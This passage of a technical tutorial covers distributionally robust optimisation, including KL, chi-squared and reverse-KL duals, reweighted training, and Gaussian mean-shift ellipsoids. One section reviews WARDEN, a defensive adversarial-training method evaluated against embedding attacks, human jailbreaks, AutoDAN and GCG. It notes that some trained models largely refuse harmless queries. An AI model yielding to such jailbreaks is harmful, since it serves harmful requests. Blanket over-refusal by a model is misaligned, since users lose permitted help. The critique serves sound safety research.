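For a $Q$ inside the ball, this expression is at least $E_Q[\ell]$, because the slack in the divergence constraint adds a non-negative term and the terms in $\eta$ cancel. Its maximum is therefore an upper bound on the worst case for any allowed multipliers. Namkoong sketches why the lowest such bound equals the true worst case. $L=1$ satisfies the divergence constraint strictly, which is enough to guarantee equality for a convex problem.

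With the constraints gone, the adversary can choose $L$ separately at each $z$. Setting the derivative with respect to $L$ to zero gives $\ell-\eta-\lambda(\ln L+1)=0$, so

$$L=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}-1\Big).$$

At this value the expression inside the average equals $\lambda L$, and the bound becomes

$$\lambda E_P\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}-1\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta.$$

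The derivative with respect to $\eta$ is zero exactly when the weights average to 1, which happens at $\eta=\lambda\ln E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]-\lambda$. Putting that back in leaves a minimisation over a single number:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\ln E_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\},\qquad L=\frac{e^{\ell/\lambda}}{E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

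This is the KL dual, the single minimisation that Hu and Hong derived.

The derivative of the expression in braces with respect to $\lambda$ is $\rho$ minus the KL divergence that the weights produce, so at the best $\lambda$ the divergence equals the radius $\rho$. A larger $\lambda$ gives flatter weights and a smaller divergence, so bisection finds the best $\lambda$ in a few dozen steps. For the four losses, $\lambda$ is about 1.90. The probability of the sample with loss 5 rises from 25% to 71.5%, and the worst-case mean is 3.96.

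The worst case rises by about $\lambda$ per extra nat of radius, so raising $\rho$ from 0.50 to 0.51 would add roughly 0.019 here.

The crossing rule has one exception. If the largest loss has probability $p$ under $P$, a radius of $-\ln p$ is enough to put all the probability on it. At that radius and above, the minimum is at $\lambda=0$ and the worst case is the largest loss. For four equally likely samples with different losses, this happens once the radius reaches $\ln 4$, about 1.39 nats.

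### Chi-squared and reverse KL

Pricing the constraints works in the same way for the other two balls. With a chi-squared constraint the adversary maximises $L(\ell-\eta)-\lambda(L-1)^2$ at each $z$. The solution is a straight line in the loss, cut off at zero because probabilities cannot be negative. After absorbing a constant into $\eta$ it reads $L=(\ell-\eta)_+/(2\lambda)$, where $(x)_+$ stands for $x$ if $x$ is positive and for 0 otherwise. The bound is then

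$$\frac{E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}{4\lambda}+\lambda(1+\rho)+\eta,$$

and minimising over $\lambda$ by hand gives the form in Namkoong's notes:

$$\max_{\chi^2(Q\|P)\le\rho}E_Q[\ell]=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\},\qquad L=\frac{(\ell-\eta)_+}{E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold. Samples with losses below it get zero weight, and samples with losses above it get weight in proportion to the excess. For the four losses, $\eta$ is 0.263, so the adversary gives zero weight to the sample with loss 0.

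With a reverse KL constraint the adversary maximises $L(\ell-\eta)+\lambda\ln L$, which gives $L=\lambda/(\eta-\ell)$. This makes sense only if $\eta$ is above every loss. Minimising over $\lambda$ leaves

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le\rho}E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\eta\ge\max\ell}\Big\{\eta-e^{-\rho}\exp\!\big(E_P[\ln(\eta-\ell)]\big)\Big\},\qquad L=\frac{\lambda}{\eta-\ell}.$$

The factor $\exp(E_P[\ln(\eta-\ell)])$ is the geometric mean of the gaps between $\eta$ and the losses, and $\lambda$ equals that mean times $e^{-\rho}$. For the four losses, $\eta$ is 5.556 and $\lambda$ is 1.613, so the worst case is $\eta-\lambda = 3.943$.

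| Loss | Under $P$ | KL, radius 0.5 | Reverse KL, radius 0.5 | Chi-squared, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 8.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 14.7% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% |
| Mean loss | 2 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.87 |

The worst-case means hardly differ, but the weights vary with the loss in different ways. Under KL, each extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by a constant factor, here 1.69. Under chi-squared, each extra unit of loss above the threshold adds a constant amount to the weight, here 0.55. The reverse KL weights are nearly flat among the low losses and rise steeply as the loss approaches $\eta$.

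The reverse KL column assumes that the four samples are the only possible outcomes. In the unrestricted ball, $\eta$ must also be at least as large as the loss at any unsampled point. Suppose the loss reaches 10 at an unsampled point in the latent space. Then $\eta$ is 10, the four samples receive only 63% of the probability, the unsampled point receives the other 37%, and the worst-case mean rises to 5.30.

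Namkoong's formula extends to divergences that penalise $L^k$ for any $k>1$. The square root and square become a root and power, both of order $k/(k-1)$, and the factor becomes $(1+\rho)^{1/k}$. At a fixed radius, a smaller $k$ makes the worst case more pessimistic.

### Small radii and the variance

When the radius is small, $\lambda$ is large and the exponential in the KL dual is close to a quadratic:

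$$\ln E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]\approx\frac{E_P[\ell]}{\lambda}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}{2\lambda^2}.$$

The dual is then approximately $E_P[\ell]+\lambda\rho+\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)/(2\lambda)$. Its minimum is at $\lambda=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)/(2\rho)}$, so

$$\text{KL:}\quad \max_Q E_Q[\ell]\approx E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)},$$

$$\text{chi-squared:}\quad \max_Q E_Q[\ell]= E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}\quad\text{while no weight reaches zero.}$$

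For a bounded loss, reverse KL has the same approximation as KL. Kuhn and colleagues prove more generally that, for bounded losses and smooth $f$, only the curvature of $f$ at 1 matters to leading order. Robust training over a small ball is therefore almost the same as training on the mean loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation, which is called variance regularisation.

For the four losses, with radii of 0.005 for KL and reverse KL and 0.01 for chi-squared, the formula gives 2.187. The exact worst cases are 2.189 for KL, 2.191 for reverse KL and 2.187 for chi-squared. At the larger radii in the table, the formula gives 3.87, which is still fairly close. But it is badly wrong for rare failures. At a KL radius of 0.5, it gives a worst-case probability of 0.1% for a one-in-a-million failure, when the true worst case is 5%.

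Why not add the penalty directly and skip the adversary? One reason is that a variance penalty punishes losses for being unusually low as well as unusually high. The penalty corresponds to unclipped chi-squared weights,

$$L=1+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}}\,\big(\ell-E_P[\ell]\big),$$

and for the four losses at radius 1 the safest sample would get $L=-0.07$. Gradient descent would then try to make the model worse on that sample. The true adversary's weights never go below zero, so the robust objective never rewards doing worse.

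The other reason to use the worst-case mean rather than a mean plus a variance is that it stays convex when the loss is convex in the parameters. Kuhn and colleagues note that minimising a mean plus a variance can be NP-hard even for a convex loss, which in practice means infeasible for large problems. Keeping convexity matters for linear models and much less for neural networks. The statistical reason for penalising variance applies to both kinds of model. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Maurer and Pontil showed in 2009 that this penalty can make the average loss on new data fall faster as the sample grows than ordinary training does.

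### The training loop

To train against the KL worst case, repeat four steps:

1. Draw $n$ latent vectors from $P$ and compute their losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ under the current parameters.
2. Find $\lambda$ by bisection. If the weights in step 3 would have a KL divergence from equal weights above $\rho$, raise $\lambda$, and otherwise lower it.
3. Set $w_i=e^{\ell_i/\lambda}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}$.
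4. Hold the weights fixed and take a gradient step on $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$.

Step 4 treats the weights as constants, even though they depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this because, at a maximum, a small change in the maximiser has no first-order effect on the value. The gradient of the worst case is therefore the weighted average of the samples' gradients. In step 3, subtracting the largest loss from all the losses before exponentiating prevents overflow without changing the weights.

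For chi-squared, steps 2 and 3 need no search when every weight is positive, because the unclipped formula applies. Otherwise, the computer searches for the threshold $\eta$. For reverse KL, it searches for an $\eta$ above the largest loss, or sets $\eta$ to the known maximum if the weights at that value sum to less than one. All of this takes negligible time compared with computing the losses and gradients.

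Sampling takes most of the computation, especially when each example has its own ball. Each example then needs its own latent samples and its own $\lambda$, so a batch of 32 examples with 64 noise vectors each takes 2,048 evaluations of the loss. Testing a finished model uses only the first three steps. The tester can then draw from the samples with probabilities $w_i$.

Solving for $\lambda$ afresh in each batch finds the worst case over a ball around the batch, not around $P$. The resulting estimate is too low on average because the minimum over $\lambda$ fits the random variation in each batch, and because the logarithm of a sample average is on average below the logarithm of the true average. If a failure occurs once in a thousand draws, 94% of batches of 64 contain no failures, so reweighting them cannot reveal it. Reweighting $n$ equally likely samples also cannot produce a likelihood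 ratio above $n$, but raising a one-in-a-million failure to 5% takes a ratio of about 50,000.

One remedy is to stop one step earlier in the derivation and keep both prices:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\lambda,\,\eta}\;E_P\Big[\lambda\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}-1\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta.$$

This is a plain average over samples, so gradients from small batches are correct on average, and gradient descent can update $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together with the model. But the gradients are noisy, because an occasional large loss produces a very large exponential. Large batches help with either version. Even then, a few samples may have most of the weight, which reduces the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate.

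Keeping $\lambda$ fixed throughout training replaces the ball with a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, so the divergence the adversary uses changes as the model improves. If training halved all four losses in the example while $\lambda$ stayed at 1.90, that divergence would fall from 0.5 to about 0.14. A fixed $\lambda$ is fine for someone who wants a penalty, but it does not maintain a stated radius.

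### When reweighting changes nothing

Optimising for the worst case can be pointless for a classifier. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They proved that the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball is an increasing function of the ordinary error under $P$, so the two objectives rank models identically.

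The two-outcome calculation for rare failures shows why. The worst-case error $q$ depends on the model only through its ordinary error $p$, and it increases with $p$. If a second model has a slightly higher error $p'$, still below $q$, then reaching $q$ from $p'$ takes a smaller divergence than reaching it from $p$, so the adversary can use the remaining radius to push the error above $q$.

For example, if two classifiers each misclassify 5% of cases, one may spread its mistakes evenly while the other makes all of them on a single minority group. With a KL radius of 0.1, both have a worst-case error of 17.3%, so robust optimisation cannot tell them apart here, even though many people would use it for that purpose.

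The theorem requires that the adversary can choose any likelihood ratio within the ball, that it puts no probability where $P$ has none, and that the worst-case error is below 1. Once the radius is large enough for a model's worst-case error to reach 1, every model with a higher ordinary error ties with it. The theorem concerns only rankings, so the 17.3% figure is still a valid bound on the error under any distribution in the ball, even though it is no more useful than the 5% figure for choosing between models.

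Classifiers learn from smooth substitutes for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy, because the gradient of the 0–1 loss is zero almost everywhere. Hu and colleagues extend a weaker form of the result to these substitutes. If the model can represent any function and $P$ is known exactly, at least one robust optimum makes the same predictions as the best classifier for $P$. For practical models with a single numerical output, they show that any point where robust training can settle is also a point where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to examples with high losses.

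Weighting each example's gradient by the KL weight $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ is the same, up to a constant, as training on the loss $\lambda e^{\ell/\lambda}$. For example, when $\lambda=1$, the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the right answer, becomes $1+e^{-m}$. This is the exponential loss plus a constant, and the exponential loss is well known for its sensitivity to mislabelled examples. A robust objective over reweighted data may therefore amount to training an ordinary classifier with a steeper loss function.

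Their experiments fit this account. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The robustly trained classifiers had a higher mean test error than ordinary ones on all eight datasets, by between 0.1 and 5.6 percentage points. By the theorem, a higher ordinary error also means a higher worst-case error over the same ball that the training was meant to guard against. Robust training did achieve the lowest worst-case smooth loss, as it should, but this did not lead to fewer mistakes.

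A loss avoids the collapse if it comes in degrees and people care about it in its own right, such as the severity of a collision or the size of a forecasting error. A model with losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 and a model with a loss of 2 every time have the same mean, but their KL worst cases at radius 0.5 are 3.96 and 2. For such losses, a steeper training loss can make the model more robust on the loss people care about, though Hu and colleagues warn that outliers in the data then become a serious problem. A graded loss that is a stand-in for counting mistakes avoids the collapse only partly.

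Restricting the adversary also avoids this, for instance by letting it change the proportions of known groups but not reweight examples within a group.

Using a separate ball around each example also breaks the equivalence. The theorem then applies within each example, but the average of the worst cases is not a function of the average error. Suppose one model fails on 5% of the noise vectors for every input, while another fails on 10% for half the inputs and never for the rest. Both fail 5% of the time overall. With a KL radius of 0.1 per example, the average worst case is 17.3% for the first model and about 13% for the second. The objective therefore favours the model whose failures are concentrated on particular inputs, which may be the opposite of what the modeller wanted.

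### Reweighting attacks on language models

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds the KL dual to adversarial training for language models. Its method, WARDEN, starts from existing methods that attack a model through its embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of a prompt inside the network. For each harmful request in the training data, gradient steps find a small perturbation of the embeddings that makes a harmful reply more likely. The model then learns to prefer a safe reply despite the perturbation.

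The older methods average the resulting losses equally. WARDEN leaves the attack alone and replaces the average with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\ln\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. This is the KL dual with one addition, a small constant $\kappa$ that charges the adversary for divergence even inside the ball. It keeps the formula from blowing up at $\lambda=0$. There are thus two adversaries: a norm-ball adversary moves the embeddings of each prompt, and a KL adversary decides how much each perturbed prompt counts. The base distribution is the batch of training examples, so the second adversary cannot introduce a new kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

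They tried two ways of setting $\lambda$. The "learned" version starts $\lambda$ at 5 and updates it by gradient descent along with the model, while the "solved" version finds the best $\lambda$ by bisection at every step. The radii ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. With a radius of 0.1 and a batch of 64, a single example could go from 1.6% of the total weight to at most 9.7%, which is a noticeable but not extreme change.

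The tests covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026. The harmful requests were 40 prompts from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, delivered as plain requests, in jailbreaks written by people, and through AutoDAN and GCG, two automated searches for a prompt that works. Another 40 simple, harmless queries checked whether the models still answered normally. WARDEN was added to three base methods: CAT and MixAT, which also train on ordinary helpful conversations, and CAPO, which does not.

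| Model, base method and treatment of $\lambda$ | Attack success, base method | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless-query score, base method | Harmless-query score, WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO, solved | 22.62% | 12.13% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO, solved | 44.12% | 20.63% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO, solved | 0% | 0.125% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, learned | 6.25% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
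| Llama-3-8B, CAT, solved | 6.25% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT, learned | 3.125% | 1.25% | 90% | 100% |

The Mistral result is the best evidence for the method. Attack success fell by more than half, with a drop for all four kinds of attack, and the model kept answering harmless queries. Zephyr's attack success fell similarly, but the last column shows that the model fails half of the harmless queries. It is probably refusing a great deal in general, and refusing everything would bring attack success to zero. The Llama-3 variant with a perfect score raises the same doubt, because the number of harmless queries it handled properly fell from 40 to 26.

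Forty prompts are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. For most of the attacks, each prompt counts for 2.5 percentage points. If we assume, pessimistically, that the four attacks on a prompt always succeed or fail together, each model faced only 40 independent trials. The standard error of the difference on Mistral is then about 10 points, and the drop of 23.5 points is still more than twice that. On Zephyr the standard error is about 8 points and the drop is 10.5, which could easily be chance. If the four attacks were fully independent, the standard errors would halve and both drops would be more than twice their standard errors. A score of zero is also weak evidence that an attack never works, because an attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 prompts about one time in twenty.

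Those calculations cover only the variation due to the choice of test prompts, but results also vary between training runs. For Llama-3, the CAT developers' released model had an attack success rate of 1.25%, while the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained with the public code had 6.25%. That 5-point gap between two runs of one method is larger than most of WARDEN's improvements over CAT and MixAT. The released model's rate is also lower than the 4.5% for WARDEN's solved version. The paper gives no error bars, and several training runs per method would reduce the uncertainty more than additional prompts would.

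A comparison on Mistral suggests that the treatment of $\lambda$ matters. Solving for $\lambda$ at each step gave an attack success rate of about 21%, learning it from a starting value of 5 gave 37%, and fixing it at 5 gave 54%. The theory would predict this order, since solving for $\lambda$ makes the adversary use its whole radius at once. But 54% is worse than the 44% for equal weights, which a large fixed $\lambda$ should approximate. Either 5 is not large compared with these losses or much of the 10-point difference is noise. Attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose at larger radii, perhaps because a few extreme examples then dominated each batch.

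The collapse result suggests that any real gain may come simply from a better-shaped loss function for this task. In its CAT version, WARDEN reweights the log-probability of the harmful reply minus that of the safe one, which is the negative of a margin. Exponential weights turn this into an exponential loss on the margin, with a steepness that adapts to each batch. A fair test would therefore compare WARDEN with a steeper loss tuned just as carefully.

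## Closed forms for Gaussians with the same covariance

Reweighting works for any base distribution, but it needs many samples, including the failures. When $P$ is Gaussian and the adversary may choose only Gaussians, exact formulas give the divergence without sampling. If the adversary must also keep the covariance of $P$, all three balls reduce to ellipsoids of mean shifts that can differ only in size.

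### KL between any two Gaussians

Let $P$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, and let $Q$ have mean $\mu+\delta$ and covariance $C$. Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, give the divergence as

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\tfrac12\Big[\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta+\big(\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)-d\big)+\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{|C|}\Big],$$

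where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and $|\cdot|$ is the determinant.

The term $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift and penalises moving the mean. The trace term is the total variance of $Q$, in units of the base variances, minus $d$, the total for $P$. It grows when $Q$ spreads out. The log-determinant term grows when $Q$ contracts and becomes infinite if $Q$ loses all its variance in some direction.

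The sum of the two covariance terms is never negative, although either term can be. Let $s_1,\dots,s_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}C$, which are the factors by which the variance changes along suitable directions. The sum is then $\sum_i(s_i-1-\ln s_i)$, which is zero only when every $s_i$ is 1.

The formula also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence when $Q$ is not Gaussian. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from a Gaussian base, as Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*. The mean term alone is therefore a lower bound, so every distribution in a KL ball of radius $\rho$ has a mean within Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{2\rho}$ of the base mean.

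Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\Big[\delta^\top C^{-1}\delta+\big(\mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}\Sigma)-d\big)+\ln\frac{|C|}{|\Sigma|}\Big].$$

Here the units for the shift come from the adversary's own covariance, so an adversary can make a shift cheaper by widening $Q$.

### Setting the covariances equal

When $C=\Sigma$, the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}C$ is the identity, whose trace is $d$, so the trace term vanishes. The determinants are equal, so the logarithm vanishes too. Both directions of KL therefore equal $m^2/2$, where $m$ is the Mahalanobis length of $\delta$.

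A derivation from the likelihood ratio takes a little longer but gives chi-squared as well. Subtracting the two log-densities,

$$\begin{aligned}\ln L(z)&=-\tfrac12(z-\mu-\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu-\delta)+\tfrac12(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\\&=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-\tfrac12\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\\&=u-\tfrac12m^2,\end{aligned}$$

where $u=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ is a single number. Under $P$ it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $m^2$. Under $Q$ its variance is the same and its mean is $m^2$. Therefore

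$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)&=E_Q[\ln L]=m^2-\tfrac12m^2=\tfrac12m^2,\\\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)&=-E_P[\ln L]=0+\tfrac12m^2=\tfrac12m^2,\\\chi^2(Q\|P)&=E_P[L^2]-1=e^{-m^2}E_P[e^{2u}]-1=e^{-m^2}e^{2m^2}-1=e^{m^2}-1.\end{aligned}$$

The chi-squared line uses the fact that $e^{2u}$ has mean $e^{2v}$ when $u$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$.

Since $L$ depends on $z$ only through $u$, comparing $P$ with $Q$ reduces to comparing a one-dimensional standard Gaussian with a copy shifted by $m$, however many coordinates $z$ has. Ali and Silvey noticed in 1966 that every f-divergence between such Gaussians is an increasing function of $m$. *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* (Nielsen and Okamura, 2022) extends the result to other symmetric families, such as the multivariate Cauchy. For those families the allowed shifts still form an ellipsoid,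 but its size has a different formula.

That paper has two misprints in its formulas. Its table gives the chi-squared divergence as $1-e^{-m^2/2}$, which cannot exceed 1, while its formula for general powers of $L-1$ gives the correct $e^{m^2}-1$. The trace in its general KL formula also swaps the two covariances.

### Converting between radii

Solving for $m$ turns each constraint into a limit on the length of the shift:

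$$\text{KL and reverse KL:}\quad m\le\sqrt{2\rho},\qquad\qquad\text{chi-squared:}\quad m\le\sqrt{\ln(1+\rho)}.$$

The limits coincide when the chi-squared radius equals $e^{2\rho}-1$, where $\rho$ is the KL radius. If the adversary may only shift the mean, the choice of divergence therefore affects only the scale on which the radius is measured.

| Shift $m$ | KL and reverse KL | Chi-squared | Error rate of the best test |
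|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 31% |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | 16% |
| 4 | 8 | about 8.9 million | 2.3% |

The last column helps in judging the size of a shift. Suppose someone sees one latent vector, equally likely to have come from $P$ or $Q$, and has to guess which. Nielsen and Okamura note that the best rule is wrong with probability $\Phi(-m/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $x$. At $m=1$ the two distributions overlap heavily, and at $m=4$ the best rule is nearly always right.

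The rule that chi-squared needs twice the KL radius works only for small shifts. A KL radius of 0.005 corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.01005, almost exactly double. But a KL radius of 0.5, which allows a shift of $m = 1$, corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 1.72. Doubling the KL radius would give a chi-squared radius of 1, which allows a shift of only 0.83. Large chi-squared radii are very awkward to tune, because raising the radius from 100 to a million raises the limit on $m$ only from 2.15 to 3.72. It is easier to state the budget as $m$ and convert it afterwards.

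The chi-squared value is useful in practice for measuring how inefficient reweighting becomes. If $N$ samples from $P$ stand in for samples from $Q$, the effective sample size is roughly $N/(1+\chi^2)$, which is $Ne^{-m^2}$ for a mean shift of $m$. A shift of 2 therefore takes about 55 samples for each effective one, and a shift of 4 takes about 8.9 million. In *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) prove that a sample much larger than $1+\chi^2$ is enough to estimate the average of any bounded quantity accurately, and show that a much smaller one fails in some limiting cases.

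*ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026) describes the same difficulty in robot control. Its planner draws random control sequences around a centre and weights them by $e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}$. This is the KL worst-case weight with the sign reversed, because the planner minimises cost. If the centre comes from a learned policy suited to a different task, the low-cost sequences lie far from it and a few samples carry nearly all the weight. With 64 samples, as in one of the paper's settings, a pure mean shift of 2 would leave an effective sample size of about 1.2. An adversary that only shifts the mean can avoid this problem by drawing $z$ from $P$ and adding $\delta$.

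### The shape of the set

Write $r$ for the limit on $m$, whichever divergence it came from. The allowed shifts satisfy

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le r^2,$$

which describes a solid ellipsoid centred on zero. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along eigenvector $i$ (the subscript distinguishes it from the price $\lambda$ in the KL dual), the semi-axis in that direction has length $r\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, or $\sqrt{2\rho\lambda_i}$ for the KL balls. An eigenvalue of zero forbids any movement in its direction, so a poor estimate of the small eigenvalues can distort the set badly.

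If the two activations have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the covariance has eigenvalues 1.8 along $(1,1)$ and 0.2 along $(1,-1)$. With a KL radius of 0.5, $r$ is 1 and the semi-axes are 1.34 and 0.45, so the ellipse is three times as long as it is wide. Moving both activations up by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.56, slightly outside the ball, while moving one up by 1 and the other down by 1 gives 5.

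The correlation also limits how far a single activation can shift on its own. At this radius, the adversary can raise the first activation by only 0.6 if the second stays fixed, but by 1 if the second rises by 0.8. In general, a coordinate can move by at most $r$ times its own standard deviation, and it reaches that maximum only when the correlated coordinates move too.

When $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$, as is usual for a generator's input noise, the coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$, so the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius $r\sigma$. If the coordinates are uncorrelated but their variances differ, the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the coordinate axes.

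No covariance produces an $\ell_\infty$ box, the set in which every coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, because an ellipsoid has no corners. The difference is large when the dimension $d$ is high, because a corner of the box is $\sqrt d$ times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, this factor is about 55.

Research on adversarial examples sometimes uses the ellipsoid directly. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) limits the change to a single input by its Mahalanobis length, because ordinary length treats all features as uncorrelated and equally spread out.

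### Whitening and projection

Whitening changes coordinates so that the ellipsoid becomes a sphere. Factor the covariance as $\Sigma=AA^\top$, for instance with a Cholesky decomposition, which makes $A$ lower triangular. Then set $w=A^{-1}(z-\mu)$. Under $P$ the new vector $w$ is standard Gaussian, and a shift of $\delta$ in $z$ is a shift of $A^{-1}\delta$ in $w$. The ordinary length of that shift is $m$, because

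$$(A^{-1}\delta)^\top(A^{-1}\delta)=\delta^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}\delta=m^2.$$

The map is invertible, so all the divergences stay the same. For the two activations,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1.33&1.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shift $(1,0.8)$ becomes $(1,0)$, which has length 1. The shift $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,-1.33)$, which has length 1.67.

An adversary that searches for the worst shift by gradient steps has to return to the ellipsoid whenever a step leaves it. This is easy in whitened coordinates, where the adversary scales any shift longer than $r$ down to length $r$. It then multiplies the shift by $A$ before adding it to $z$. For a random starting point, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) draws a point uniformly from the unit ball and maps it into the ellipsoid with a Cholesky factor.

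Someone who prefers to work in the original coordinates needs the nearest point of the ellipsoid to a proposed shift $a$. Minimising $\tfrac12\|x-a\|^2$ subject to $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x\le r^2$, with a multiplier $\tau$ for the constraint, gives $x-a+\tau\Sigma^{-1}x=0$. Along each eigenvector this equation shrinks $a$ by a factor of $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, so only $\tau$ is left to find:

1. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$ of $\Sigma$ once, and keep them for later projections.
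2. Find the components $c_i=v_i^\top a$. If $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i\le r^2$, the shift is already allowed, so return $a$ unchanged.
3. Otherwise, solve $\sum_i \lambda_ic_i^2/(\lambda_i+\tau)^2=r^2$ for $\tau>0$ by Newton's method, starting from $\tau=0$.
4. Return $\sum_i \dfrac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}\,c_iv_i$.

The left side in step 3 is convex and decreases steadily as $\tau$ grows, so there is exactly one solution and Newton's method converges to it without overshooting. *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations Arising* (2016) also rotates into the eigenvectors and starts Newton's method from zero. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016), which projects many points onto one ellipsoid, recommends preprocessing the matrix. Eom and Park (2025), in *Differential Dynamic Programming for the Optimal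 Control Problem with an Ellipsoidal Target*, give an equivalent formula, but it mistakenly returns $x-o$ instead of $x$ when the point $x$ is already inside an ellipsoid centred at $o$.

For the two activations with $r=1$, suppose a gradient step produces the shift $(2,0)$. Newton's method gives $\tau\approx0.748$, and the nearest allowed shift is $(0.92,0.50)$. Scaling $(2,0)$ down until it meets the constraint would give $(0.6,0)$, which is further from $(2,0)$.

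An adversary that mixes the two coordinate systems can understate the worst case, even on a linear loss. Suppose the loss is the first activation, so the gradient is always $(1,0)$. If the adversary takes steps in the original coordinates and scales down after each one, it converges to $(0.6,0)$ and raises the loss by 0.6. The best allowed shift is $(1,0.8)$, which raises the loss by 1. Both the exact projection and scaling in whitened coordinates find this shift. In general, for a loss with constant gradient $g$, the best shift is $r\Sigma g/\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}$, which points along $\Sigma g$ rather than $g$.

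### The effect of dimension

A shift that is large in two dimensions can be tiny in five hundred, relative to a typical draw's distance from the mean. If $z$ comes from $P$, the squared Mahalanobis length of $z-\mu$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, a fact Eom and Park use when fitting an ellipsoid to data. (This is the probability distribution, not the chi-squared divergence.) Its mean is $d$, so a typical draw lies at a Mahalanobis distance of about $\sqrt d$ from $\mu$, and in high dimensions nearly all draws lie close to that distance.

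For a generator with 512 noise coordinates, a typical draw has length about 22.6. A mean shift of that length gives a KL divergence of $d/2$, or 256 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of around $10^{222}$. The longest shift allowed by a KL radius of 0.5 is less than a twentieth as long as a typical draw. For the ellipsoid to contain 95% of draws, the KL radius must be about 3 nats in two dimensions and about 283 nats in 512.

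The numbers are larger still for hidden activations when each example has its own Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma$ equal to that of activations across examples. The difference between two randomly chosen activations has covariance $2\Sigma$, so the KL divergence between their Gaussians averages $d$ nats. In a layer with 4,096 units, this average is 4,096 nats, so a radius of a few nats covers only a small neighbourhood of one example and is far too small to reach the others.

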